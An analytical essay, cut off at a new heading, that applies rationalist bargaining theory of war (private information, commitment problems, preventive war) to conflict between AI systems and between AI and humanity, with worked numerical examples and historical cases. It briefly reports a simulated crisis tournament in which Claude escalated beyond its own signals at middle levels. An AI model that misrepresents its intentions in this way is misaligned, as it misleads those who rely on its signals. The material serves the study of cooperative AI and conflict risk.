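# Private information and commitment problems as causes of war between AI actors

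## Why war between rational parties is a puzzle

The bargaining model of war explains war as a failure to agree on a division that both sides prefer to fighting. It comes from political science, where James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) stated it briefly and exactly for two states. Because war destroys things, two parties who can roughly foresee how a war would go could agree on terms that reflect the forecast and keep what they would have lost by fighting. Writers on AI have since used the model to think about conflict between AI systems, or between AI systems and people. An AI system acts on a decision procedure, meaning the program, or the trained network with its instructions, that determines what it does in each situation. Another system might in principle examine that procedure, a circumstance that states never faced. This raises the question of what two AI systems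 would still have to fight about if they could read each other's decision procedures.

In an early exchange on an internet forum, one writer argued that war wastes resources, so it happens only when two agents disagree about how it would end, which means at least one of them is wrong. The writer concluded that sufficiently rational agents would not fight, because they would agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion. Another participant replied with Fearon's paper, which argues that rational states can still fight because they have private information or cannot commit to keeping their promises. This participant conceded that superintelligent systems might overcome the commitment problem, but private information seemed harder to overcome, because a party that might have to fight gains by exaggerating its strength. The first writer then proposed that the two systems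 bind themselves in advance to a procedure for predicting the outcome. The other suspected that a lack of information severe enough to cause a fight would also prevent them from agreeing on the procedure. Neither could point to a formal model that would settle the question.

### The one-round model

In Fearon's own model, two sides, A and B, dispute something they can divide. A's share is x, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest, 1 − x. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Rationalist Theories of War*, picture x as a border on a line between A's capital at 0 and B's capital at 1. The further the border lies from A's capital, the more land A holds. In the simplest case, each side values a share at its size, so half the land is worth twice as much as a quarter.

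If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Both sides pay for the war whoever wins it, A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero. War is then a lottery with an entry fee, and each side can work out what a ticket is worth:

A's value for war = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

B's value for war = 1 − p − cB

Each side's cost of war is measured relative to how much it values the prize. If a war costs A $20, cA is 0.2 if A values the whole prize at $100 and 0.5 if A values it at only $40. A low cA can therefore mean that fighting costs A little or that A cares a great deal about winning. A side's resolve is its willingness to bear the costs of war for the stakes at issue, so high resolve is represented by a low cost in this notation.

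A prefers a settlement to war when its share x is more than p − cA. B prefers the settlement when its share, 1 − x, is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − cA and p + cB to war, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB (less if it is cut off at 0 or 1), and it is never empty because both costs are positive.

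The width of the range does not depend on p. A higher p shifts the whole range in A's favour, so a stronger A can expect better terms, but an uneven balance of power does not by itself narrow the range or make agreement less attractive.

In Fearon's example, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or either can start a war in which each has an even chance of winning the whole sum and each pays $20. War is worth $30 to each of them, which is the expected $50 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than that, and any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. In the notation, p is 0.5, each cost is 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Linch's explainer *The Puzzle of War* gives an example with unequal sides, where the prize is 10 million gold pieces, the stronger side wins 60% of the time, and war costs each side 2 million. War is worth 4 million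 to the stronger side and 2 million to the weaker, so both do better than by fighting if the stronger side gets between 4 and 8 million and the weaker side gets the rest.

The range does not determine which settlement the parties reach. In the $100 example, the two war values add up to $60, so peace saves the remaining $40. Each dollar of that $40 goes to one person at the expense of the other, so the two could still argue over how to divide it even if they agreed about every fact in the model.

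### Why the usual explanations fall short

Whatever division a war ends in, the two sides could have had the same division without the losses from fighting. Fearon calls this inefficiency *ex post* (after the fact), and it holds even if the losses are small and the winner is pleased with the result. Wars that leaders choose deliberately are therefore puzzling too, because a leader who expects to gain from a war would do better to get the same gains without one. Historians often treat only unwanted wars, which leaders stumbled into, as puzzling, and not wanted wars, which leaders judged to be worth the gamble. Both sides know before the fighting starts that they will lose something by it, so both have a reason to look for a deal. Explaining war between rational parties requires identifying what stops them from finding a deal or agreeing to it.

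Anarchy, one of the most familiar explanations for war, does not by itself explain why two parties would fight when both would prefer a settlement. International relations scholars use the word to mean that no authority stands above states to enforce agreements or punish the use of force. Kenneth Waltz made this a root cause of war, and it does explain why states are able to use force. Fearon keeps anarchy in his account, but he asks which particular bargain fails because no one can enforce it. He finds such bargains in preventive and preemptive war, among other cases. An explanation of war between AI systems needs the same detail. We have reason to worry if no court or police force could control two powerful AI systems, but that does not by itself explain why they would fight each other.

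The other explanation, that war breaks out when the expected gains exceed the expected costs, is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the parties don't revise the division instead. Suppose that A now holds $10 of the $100 and B holds $90, and that each would get $30 on average from war. A would then gain $20 on average by attacking. Since A is willing to fight, B has a reason to offer A more. If B gave A another $30, for example, A would have $40 and B would have $60, and both would do better than by fighting.

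If both sides agree on p, they cannot both prefer war to the same peaceful division. If A holds a share q, A prefers war only when q is below p − cA, and B prefers war only when q is above p + cB. No q meets both conditions, so at most one side prefers war, and the other can offer it a larger share that both prefer to fighting.

### What the result assumes

The model assumes that each side is a single rational actor with one set of aims, and that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be the more accurate name for his subject. He sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, which he considers important but separate. It is an open question how well these assumptions describe AI systems, which may have parts with conflicting aims.

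The two sides must also recognise that there is one true chance of victory, though they may estimate it differently. If each person in the $100 example felt certain of winning, each would value war at $80 and no split could satisfy them both. But rational parties know they cannot both be right, so they know that a range of acceptable splits exists even when they cannot see where it lies. Linch reports a game theorist's doubt about such disagreement, based on theorems from financial economics which suggest that rational actors who start from common assumptions should not be able to agree to disagree. This is a problem for explaining wars by two openly conflicting forecasts, but less of a problem for explaining wars in which one side is unsure how much its opponent will concede and asks for too much.

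The argument assumes that neither side loves risk, and the existence of a range of settlements that both prefer to war depends on this assumption more than the simple formulas suggest. Suppose two cautious parties are dividing $100 and value a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to them as the whole. With even odds of winning, each would accept anything over $25 to avoid war, even if war cost nothing. If they were instead gamblers who valued a share at its square, half the prize would be worth only a quarter as much as the whole. With even odds, and with war costing each side 0.2 of the value of the whole prize, both would insist on about $55, which is impossible when there is only $100 to divide. Fearon thinks that few leaders have had such a taste for risk, since a ruler who keeps accepting such gambles can expect to lose the state in the end.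 His argument is about people who want to keep territory and power, and whether it applies to an AI system would depend on what that system values.

Last, the stakes must be divisible, so that some feasible settlement always falls inside the range. A dispute over which of two princes takes a throne may not meet this condition.

If the parties are rational and unitary and a bargaining range exists, war has three candidate causes. The first is private information. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and may gain by misrepresenting them, so talking does not reveal which settlements the other would accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some agreement to war but at least one would later gain by breaking it. The third is an indivisible stake, which the parties cannot share in the proportions a settlement would need.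 Fearon accepts the third as logically sound but finds it less compelling than the others, because parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots.

### Which AI actors, and what they might inspect

"AI actors" covers three situations. In one, states remain the parties but AI systems make their decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which frontier models made the decisions. Over 21 games, Anthropic's model Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at the middle levels it went further than its signals 70% of the time. An opponent who relied on those signals at the middle levels would often have underestimated how far Claude would escalate. These figures are weak evidence about real crises, because a simulated war does no real harm to either side.

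AI systems may also be parties themselves, bargaining with one another over things that they or their owners want. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists possible examples, including shares of computing power, legal settlements, and the contents of the document that specifies how a jointly trained successor should behave. Computing power can be divided about as finely as money, but it may not be possible to divide the character of a single successor that finely.

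Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. He argues that information and commitment failures are especially likely between the two because people find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works, and because the two sides analyse information differently.

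The mix of parties matters because one party may be able to inspect the other but not be inspected in return. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect that machines may communicate faster with each other than people do and follow the principles of rational choice more closely, which would bring them nearer to the model of rational parties. Mixed groups of machines and people are more difficult. For example, self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who edge forward at a junction.

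"Inspection" is also a loose word, and much of the disagreement over whether AI systems would escape war depends on what it means. Suppose that A can examine B in the $100 dispute. If A sees B's capabilities (its weapons, computing power and plans), A can combine them with what it knows of itself to work out that the odds are even. But A still does not know how much B would concede, because B's limit is p + cB and A has learned only p. To learn cB, A must also see B's preferences, meaning how B weighs the costs of war against the stakes. A can then work out that B does better to let A have anything up to $70 than to fight.

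B may still refuse. Its instructions might forbid it to concede more than half, however much it loses by refusing, and then a demand for $65 leads to a war that A could not have predicted from B's preferences. To predict it, A has to see B's decision procedure, the rule that will produce B's action. Even then, A learns only B's current procedure, which B or its owner may replace after the deal.

Dafoe and colleagues draw a similar line between understanding the world, understanding another agent's preferences and understanding its behaviour. They note that knowing each other's strategies well enough is all agents need to find and sustain whatever cooperation is feasible. But they think agents generally cannot learn this from watching behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies to compute, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and agents have reasons to misrepresent theirs.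 A readable decision procedure would let agents observe each other's strategies directly and might make misrepresentation harder. The computational problem would remain, since a system can have another's entire program and still be unable to work out what that program will do in a crisis.

This assumes that B lets A inspect it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will create new gaps in information and new ways to close them. It adds that as the agents become more capable, their own incentive to keep secrets is likely to be the main limit on what they tell each other.

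## Private information and the incentive to mislead

The most that B will concede without fighting is p + cB, so A can be unsure of B's limit for two reasons. It may not know p, because B's forces, plans or allies are better or worse than they look. Or it may know p exactly but not cB, and so be unsure of B's resolve. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, an explanation that involves only p. Fearon showed that two sides who agree completely about who would win can still fight if A doesn't know cB.

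### The trade-off between risk and return

In Fearon's model, A makes a single demand for a share x, and B either accepts or fights. If A knew cB, it would demand exactly p + cB and B would give way. Suppose instead that both sides know p is 0.5 and A's cost is 0.1, but B could be either of two types that A cannot tell apart. A resolute B has a cost of 0.1 and concedes at most 0.6, while an irresolute B has a cost of 0.4 and concedes up to 0.9. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is resolute.

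Both types accept a demand of 0.6, so A can have 0.6 for certain. If A demands 0.9, the irresolute type accepts, but the resolute type fights and A gets only its war value of 0.4. On average the larger demand brings

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

This is more than 0.6, so A demands 0.9 and runs a 30% risk of war. A demand of 0.8 would carry the same risk for a smaller reward, and both types would fight over anything above 0.9.

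The larger demand gets A 0.3 more than the safe demand if B gives way and 0.2 less if B fights, so A does better on average by gambling whenever it thinks B is less than 60% likely to be resolute. In general, if cL is the resolute type's cost and cH the irresolute type's, A gambles when the chance of a resolute B is below (cH − cL) / (cH + cA). A higher cost of war makes A more cautious, but A may still gamble. If war cost A 0.5 instead of 0.1, the larger demand would still bring 0.63 on average and A would still make it.

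The gamble lowers the two sides' combined payoff by 0.06 on average, because it leads to war in 30% of cases and war destroys 0.2 of the prize's value. A still gains 0.15 on average, but only because an irresolute B gets 0.1 instead of the 0.4 it would have got from the safe demand. A resolute B gets 0.4 either way.

Fearon also works out the case in which cB can take any value in a range. A keeps raising its demand until the gain from the types of B that would still accept a little more equals the loss from those the increase would push into war. If cB were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, for example, A would do best to demand 0.7, and B would fight 40% of the time, even though A could have had 0.5 with no risk of war. Under broad conditions, some risk of war remains if A's own cost is small enough.

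Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, distinguishes this kind of risk-taking from a mistake. A knows the odds and makes the demand that is best on average, but B sometimes turns out to be the resolute type. A historian who looks only at the cases that ended in war may think the leader underestimated the opponent, even though the leader would have been right to make the same demand again.

### Why asking does not help

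A's problem is that it doesn't know how much B would concede, so it seems that A could ask. A resolute B has a reason to answer, because it would like to avoid the war.

But suppose A believed the answer, and demanded 0.6 from any B that claimed to be resolute and 0.9 from any B that did not. An irresolute B would keep 0.4 by lying and 0.1 by telling the truth, so it would lie. Every type of B would send whichever message brought the smallest demand, so A would learn nothing from the message and would go back to demanding 0.9. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because a speaker gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them.

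Fearon proves that in every equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B could not speak. B's announcements may still shift A's beliefs. He conjectures that the result also holds when A randomises. It can fail if the parties expect to meet often enough in similar disputes, because a reputation for honesty then becomes worth keeping. It also depends on B being able to offer only words. With verifiable disclosure, B could withhold information but not fake it, so a resolute B could prove that it is resolute.

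### Costly signals

B can make its message believable by doing something it would not do if it lacked resolve. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved empty.

A signal that uses up resources may not reveal B's type, because a bluffing B may have more to gain from being believed. Suppose that once A knows B's type, the two sides settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range. If B is resolute, A's share can range from 0.4 to 0.6, so B gets 0.5. If B is irresolute, A's share can range from 0.4 to 0.9, so B gets 0.35. An irresolute B therefore gains 0.15 if A mistakes it for the resolute type. A resolute B gains only 0.1 from convincing A, because it can fight and get 0.4 if A fails to recognise it. An irresolute B would give up any fixed amount that a resolute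 B would give up to send the signal, so A cannot use such a signal to tell them apart.

Mobilising troops can show that B is resolute only because it risks starting a war, which would be worse for an irresolute B. Suppose war might break out before the two sides can settle. It would leave a resolute B with 0.4 instead of 0.5, and an irresolute B with 0.1 instead of 0.5. Once the chance of war reaches 37.5%, an irresolute B's expected loss (0.375 × 0.4, or 0.15) cancels what it would gain by bluffing. A resolute B's expected loss is less than 0.04, so it still prefers to mobilise.

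This is why Fearon says that costly signals do not generally remove the risk of war and may increase it. If A already thought B was probably resolute, A would make a demand that either a resolute or an irresolute B would accept, and there would be no war. A resolute B might still mobilise to get better terms, and so create a risk of war that did not exist before.

War itself can be a signal. A state may fight over something of little value so that others do not conclude it gives way easily. Some people explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam this way. A small nation may fight a war it expects to lose to show that it is hard to subdue. A rising state may look for a conflict because others do not yet believe in its new strength.

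Slantchev argues that anyone who explains war by private information must also explain how fighting removes the problem, since 64% of wars since 1815 ended in a compromise while both sides could have fought on. In his example, A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A strong B would hold out for $2.5 billion of it, and a weak B would rather give up everything than fight to the end. Each battle costs a strong B $100 million and a weak B $500 million. If A conceded $2.5 billion after one battle, a weak B would pose as strong, fight that battle and come out $2 billion ahead. After five battles, the bluff would cost a weak B as much as it gained. A strong B can therefore prove its strength by fighting five battles, and still comes out $2 billion ahead.

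Wars between states have a median length of less than six months, so the typical one fits this account, but civil wars fit it badly. Of 123 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted more than five years, and Slantchev finds it hard to believe that the combatants needed so long to learn about each other. Learning also doesn't always bring peace. Following the political scientist Robert Powell, Slantchev notes that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, then fought in 1939 after it had found out.

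### Whether both sides can rationally expect to win

Blainey argues that war comes when each side thinks it would do well by fighting, which political scientists call mutual optimism. Such beliefs could clearly eliminate the bargaining range, but it is less certain that rational parties could hold them.

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability. If two general staffs had identical files and still disagreed about p, at least one would have reasoned badly. The complexity of war may well produce such disagreements, but Fearon classes them as bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people can reason. Fully rational parties can disagree about p only if they have different information. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that, even with different information, rational parties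 who began with the same beliefs cannot hold different estimates once the estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Each would treat the other's confidence as evidence and take it into account.

In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), the political scientists Fey and Ramsay illustrate the reasoning with a bet. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice has rolled a 4, which beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob would agree only with a 4 or higher, so if he agrees, Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should therefore play only with a 5 or 6, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. A 5 can then only tie or lose too, which leaves only sixes. Two players with sixes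 would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a similar result, that war never occurs in equilibrium under certain assumptions. They assume that both sides start from common beliefs and process their private information rationally, and that war is a public event, so both sides know when it is happening. They also assume that war breaks out only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can instead choose a settlement whose terms do not depend on how they behaved in the crisis.

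The proof considers all the situations in which the two sides would fight. On average across these situations, each side must expect at least as much from war, net of costs, as from the settlement. But the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement, so they cannot both do at least as well by fighting once the costs of war are subtracted.

The assumptions about rationality matter less than one might expect. Fey and Ramsay show that war still does not occur if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice what an absence of news implies. War can occur if the two parties start with different beliefs, since they may then disagree for reasons that no exchange of evidence would remove.

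*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar's 2011 reply to Fey and Ramsay, criticizes their model's assumptions about how war and peace come about. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. If the available settlement gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, B would rather fight. But in Fey and Ramsay's model, A can impose this settlement and B cannot fight instead. Both sides know everything in this example, so peace holds because A can impose terms, not because of what either side believes.

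The comparison with betting fails for the same reason. Alice can refuse to play and lose nothing, whatever Bob prefers, but a state that does not want to fight has to give its opponent terms at least as good as war. Behaviour also reveals less in a crisis, because a state may pretend to be willing to fight to get better terms. Alice gains nothing by pretending to want a bad bet, so her willingness to bet is good evidence of a high roll. The chain of inferences that stopped the bet therefore does not start in a crisis.

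Fey and Ramsay also objected to the ultimatum model. Once B refuses A's demand, A knows that it faces the stronger type and would rather offer more than fight. It goes to war only because the model doesn't allow a second offer. Fey and Ramsay argued that if the two sides had a hotline, at least one would call with an offer that the other would accept. They also doubted that A could realistically commit to a final demand, or that A should hold all the bargaining power.

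Slantchev and Tarar answer that A's change of mind after a refusal depends on B having only two types. Suppose B's chance of winning could be 3/4, 1/2 or 1/4 and each side's cost of war is 0.1. If A puts the chance of the middle type at 1/3 and the chance of the strongest at 0.3, it will begin with an offer that only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, A would next make an offer that the middle type would accept but the strongest would not, and so run a further risk of war. They also show that if A can reopen talks without limit whenever B decides to fight, war never occurs, but A never concedes anything, because B cannot attack without A's consent. The risk that talks will end in war gives A a reason to offer more.

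The remaining disagreement is about what counts as optimism. Suppose that each side's cost of war is 0.1, that A would win 60% of the time against a weak B and 30% against a strong one, and that A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is strong. A can demand 0.4, which both types accept, or 0.7, which a weak B accepts but a strong B fights. The larger demand brings A an average of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so A makes it, and war follows if B is strong. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism, because A is confident enough that B is weak to make the larger demand, and B is in fact strong. In their version of the model, war occurs if and only if both conditions hold.

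Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that only B has private information in this model, and that A's optimism is about whether B will accept its demand, not whether A would win. They count two sides as mutually optimistic only if the values the sides place on war add up to more than the whole prize. In the example, A puts its chance of winning at 48% on average, so it values war at 0.38, and a strong B values war at 0.6. The sum is 0.98, so by this test the sides are not mutually optimistic. War still occurs, even though both sides would prefer giving A a share of, say, 0.39 to fighting. Fey and Ramsay show that the link between mutual optimism and war also fails to hold if A has even a little private information.

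They also defend their earlier assumptions as a thought experiment meant to isolate the effect of mutual optimism, not to describe a crisis realistically. That defence is fair, but it limits what we can learn from the theorem about real adversaries, who usually cannot impose peace on each other. Both sides of the dispute accept that private information can cause war. The trade-off between risk and return better explains how it does so, and it does not require both parties to expect victory.

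The source of the uncertainty still matters. If A is unsure only about B's costs, its own value for war is the same against either type, so it only needs to know how likely B is to fight. If A is unsure about B's strength, the type most likely to refuse is also the type A is least likely to beat. A therefore has to judge a possible war by the opponents who would choose to fight it, rather than by the average opponent.

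### July 1914

In July 1914, German leaders secretly backed Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia. Whether this would lead to a wider war depended on what Russia and Britain would do. Fearon asks why the Germans did not simply ask them.

On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier Jagow, the German foreign secretary, had written to his ambassador in London that there was sure to be "some blustering" in St Petersburg. Russia would have given the same warning if it meant to back down, so Berlin could learn little from it about whether Russia would fight. When the ambassador in London began to report on 26 July that Britain might join France and Russia, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, warned that France and Britain might pledge support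 to Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing.

Bethmann also hid how firmly he supported Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. That could have turned British opinion against Germany and cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and he pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. As a result Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it had become much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

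This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the documents show leaders discounting statements for the reason given in the theory. It is weaker evidence that private information was enough to cause the war. German leaders also feared Russia's growing power, which made them more willing to take the risk, and a model that treats each state as a single actor cannot account for Bethmann's concern about the Social Democrats.

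### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War as an example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. When Japan's leaders decided on war on 4 February 1904, their chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of winning if they attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to 140%, and no division of the stakes could have satisfied both unless the combined costs of war were at least 40% of the value of the stakes.

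Much of the gap came from what Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Almost all historians who have studied the case closely agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise. But the Tsar made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the 1903 negotiations because he and his advisers believed Japan would not dare to attack.

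Japan could have tried to correct them. A bare claim that its army was good would not have been credible, because a weak Japan could have made the same claim. Explaining how it planned to win could have convinced Russia, but it would also have helped Russia to prepare. Suppose that revealing the plan cut Japan's chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Russia would then have correctly put Japan's chance at 30%, and Japan could have expected worse terms. This loss of military advantage is a different obstacle from the one Russia faced in July 1914, when Berlin had no reason to believe its warnings.

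Fearon conceded in 1995 that nobody had worked out the theory of this second obstacle. He also had a more general doubt about disagreements over strength. If leaders reasoned as the model assumes, an opponent's refusal to back down should sometimes make them less confident of winning. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. Russia's confidence in 1904 may therefore have been due as much to poor reasoning as to information Japan kept secret.

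## Commitment problems and shifting power

Britain decided to fight Hitler after it had found out what he wanted. This is hard to explain if private information is the only cause of war, because two sides should then become less likely to fight as they learn more about each other. In a letter quoted in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), written a few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to take land in the East. Uncertainty may explain the timing of the war, because on the eve of the attack on Poland Hitler still expected Britain and France to stay out. But it is a poor explanation of the air offensive he ordered in August 1940, after eleven months of war with Britain and its repeated refusals to negotiate.

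A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know the odds, the costs and each other's aims, because each also knows when the other would gain by breaking a promise. Such a war cannot occur in the one-round model, because A never demands too much once it knows B's limit. Inspecting each other's weapons and preferences would not help, because the two sides would learn nothing new.

### Striking first

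Fearon begins with the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace.

Two states are in the same position if whoever attacks first is much more likely to win. Suppose A and B share the stakes evenly. Each has a 65% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 35% chance if the other does, and the odds are even if both strike at once. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

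| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.55 |
| **A strikes** | 0.55, 0.25 | 0.4, 0.4 |

If B waits, A gets 0.55 by striking and 0.5 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 0.4 by striking back at once and 0.25 by waiting. A therefore does better by striking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both strike and get 0.4 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had waited.

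Dividing the stakes differently would not help. Each side needs at least 0.55 to give up its first strike, and there is only 1 to share. In general, let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A holds back only if its share is at least pf − cA, and B holds back only if A's share is at most ps + cB. No share meets both conditions when

pf − ps > cA + cB

Here the difference in odds is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. Both sides would still prefer any split between 0.4 and 0.6 over a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. But under any of those splits, at least one side would gain by attacking first.

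People often get out of a Prisoner's Dilemma by playing it repeatedly, since each can punish the other later for cheating. That does not work for the gunslingers, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate.

Fearon finds a commitment problem only where attacking improves a state's odds of winning. If attacking only reduces a state's losses compared with defending, fewer settlements are safe, but there is no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely without favouring the attacker, states that care most about survival have more reason to avoid war.

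He also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but he finds none who reasoned that one side was bound to attack however they settled their disputes. They had also all lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more plausibly make other causes of war worse. If the odds in the example were 55% and 45%, the safe settlements would run from 0.45 to 0.55, half the width of the original range. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, would then be more likely to leave no settlement that both sides would keep.

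With these smaller odds and an even split, each side would prefer to wait if it expected the other to wait (0.5 against 0.45), and to strike if it expected an attack (0.4 against 0.35). Some scholars describe preemptive war this way. Fearon thinks two states in this situation could easily avoid war by talking, since both would be content with peace.

### Rising power

Preventive war is war begun by a side that expects to grow relatively weaker. Fearon argues that such a side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears being attacked, which is the reason people often give. War will still be costly later, so the stronger side will usually prefer to use its strength to get better terms. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much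 harder bargain.

The rising side doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak, so it has a strong reason to promise restraint. To see why the promise may not be enough, suppose that A and B divide a new prize worth 1 in every round, forever. A prize in the next round is worth 0.9 as much to them as a prize now, one in the round after that 0.81, and so on. The 0.9 is their discount factor, δ, which is higher for more patient parties. The whole stream is worth 1 / (1 − δ), or 10. Either side can go to war in any round. The winner then takes everything from that round on, but the war destroys a fraction d of it, here 0.2.

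A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and will be 0.7 from the next round on. If B fights now, B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 and A can expect 2.4, and the war destroys the other 2 of the 10 at stake. If A took 0.34 of every round and B took 0.66, A would have 3.4 and B would have 6.6, so each would be better off by 1 than in a war.

But A won't stick to 0.34. From the next round, it could fight and expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each prize, so it will settle for no less. B can therefore count on at most 0.44 of each later prize. Even if A gives up the whole of the current prize, B gets at most

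1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96

This is less than 5.6, so B attacks. The attack also leaves A worse off, and A would have given up some of its future gains to avoid it if B could have believed A's promise to do so.

Powell derives the general condition. Let V be the value of the whole stream, let WA and WB be what each side can expect from fighting now, and let WA′ be what A can expect from fighting in the next round. A can offer B the current prize and, later, whatever A could not get for itself by fighting. B therefore fights if

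WB > 1 + δ(V − WA′)

The whole stream is the current prize plus the discounted value of everything after it, so V = 1 + δV. Using this and rearranging gives

δWA′ − WA > V − (WA + WB)

The left side is how much A's power grows in one round. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two sides save by not fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the surplus is 2. Powell finds the same condition in models of coups and long civil wars, where one faction also has to trust another that will soon be stronger.

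With these numbers, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than about 0.31 in one round to cause war. The threshold falls as the parties become more patient, and approaches d / (1 − d), or 0.25, as the discount factor nears one.

The speed of the rise matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning still went from 0.3 to 0.7, but in four steps of 0.1. A could let B have the whole prize for four rounds and 0.44 of each prize after that. This would be worth about 6.3 to B, more than B would expect to get by fighting. Differences in economic growth tend to change the balance between states slowly, though rapid AI progress might change it much faster.

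Patience makes B more likely to fight, whereas in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it makes cooperation easier to sustain. In this example, B fights if the discount factor multiplied by A's later chance of winning is more than 0.55. A's later chance must therefore exceed about 61% if the discount factor is 0.9, and about 79% if it is 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.5, no rise in A's chance is large enough, because B values the present so much that it would rather take the whole of the current prize than fight.

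Fearon's own condition for preventive war looks different:

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

Here p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after its rise. B suffers a loss from war only once, whereas in Powell's version war permanently destroys part of the prize. If that single loss is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9, a rise from 30% to 34% is enough to cause war, because 0.2 is small compared with the whole stream, which is worth 10. Estimates of how dangerous a shift in power is therefore depend heavily on whether the damage from war lasts.

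A can sometimes avoid the war by limiting its own strength. If A could reliably hold its chance of winning at 60% in the example, B could get up to 5.68 by keeping the peace and would not attack. A would then get at least 4.3, more than the 2.4 it would expect from war. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. B could also avoid the war if it could bind itself to fight next round rather than accept A's higher demands, because its bargaining position would then not get worse. Without a way to bind itself, B will give in next round, and A knows it. A decision procedure that the other side can read might make either promise believable.

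The evidence from 1914 only partly supports the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Austria could not have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Still, German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of decline did not produce the war by itself.

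Powell's condition also covers the first-strike game. If A bargains instead of attacking, B can strike first, and A's chance of winning drops from 65% to 35%. This shift of 0.3 exceeds the 0.25 that patient parties can absorb without war when fighting destroys a fifth of the stakes. The shift comes entirely from A's decision to bargain, since neither side's army has grown.

### Assets that bring power

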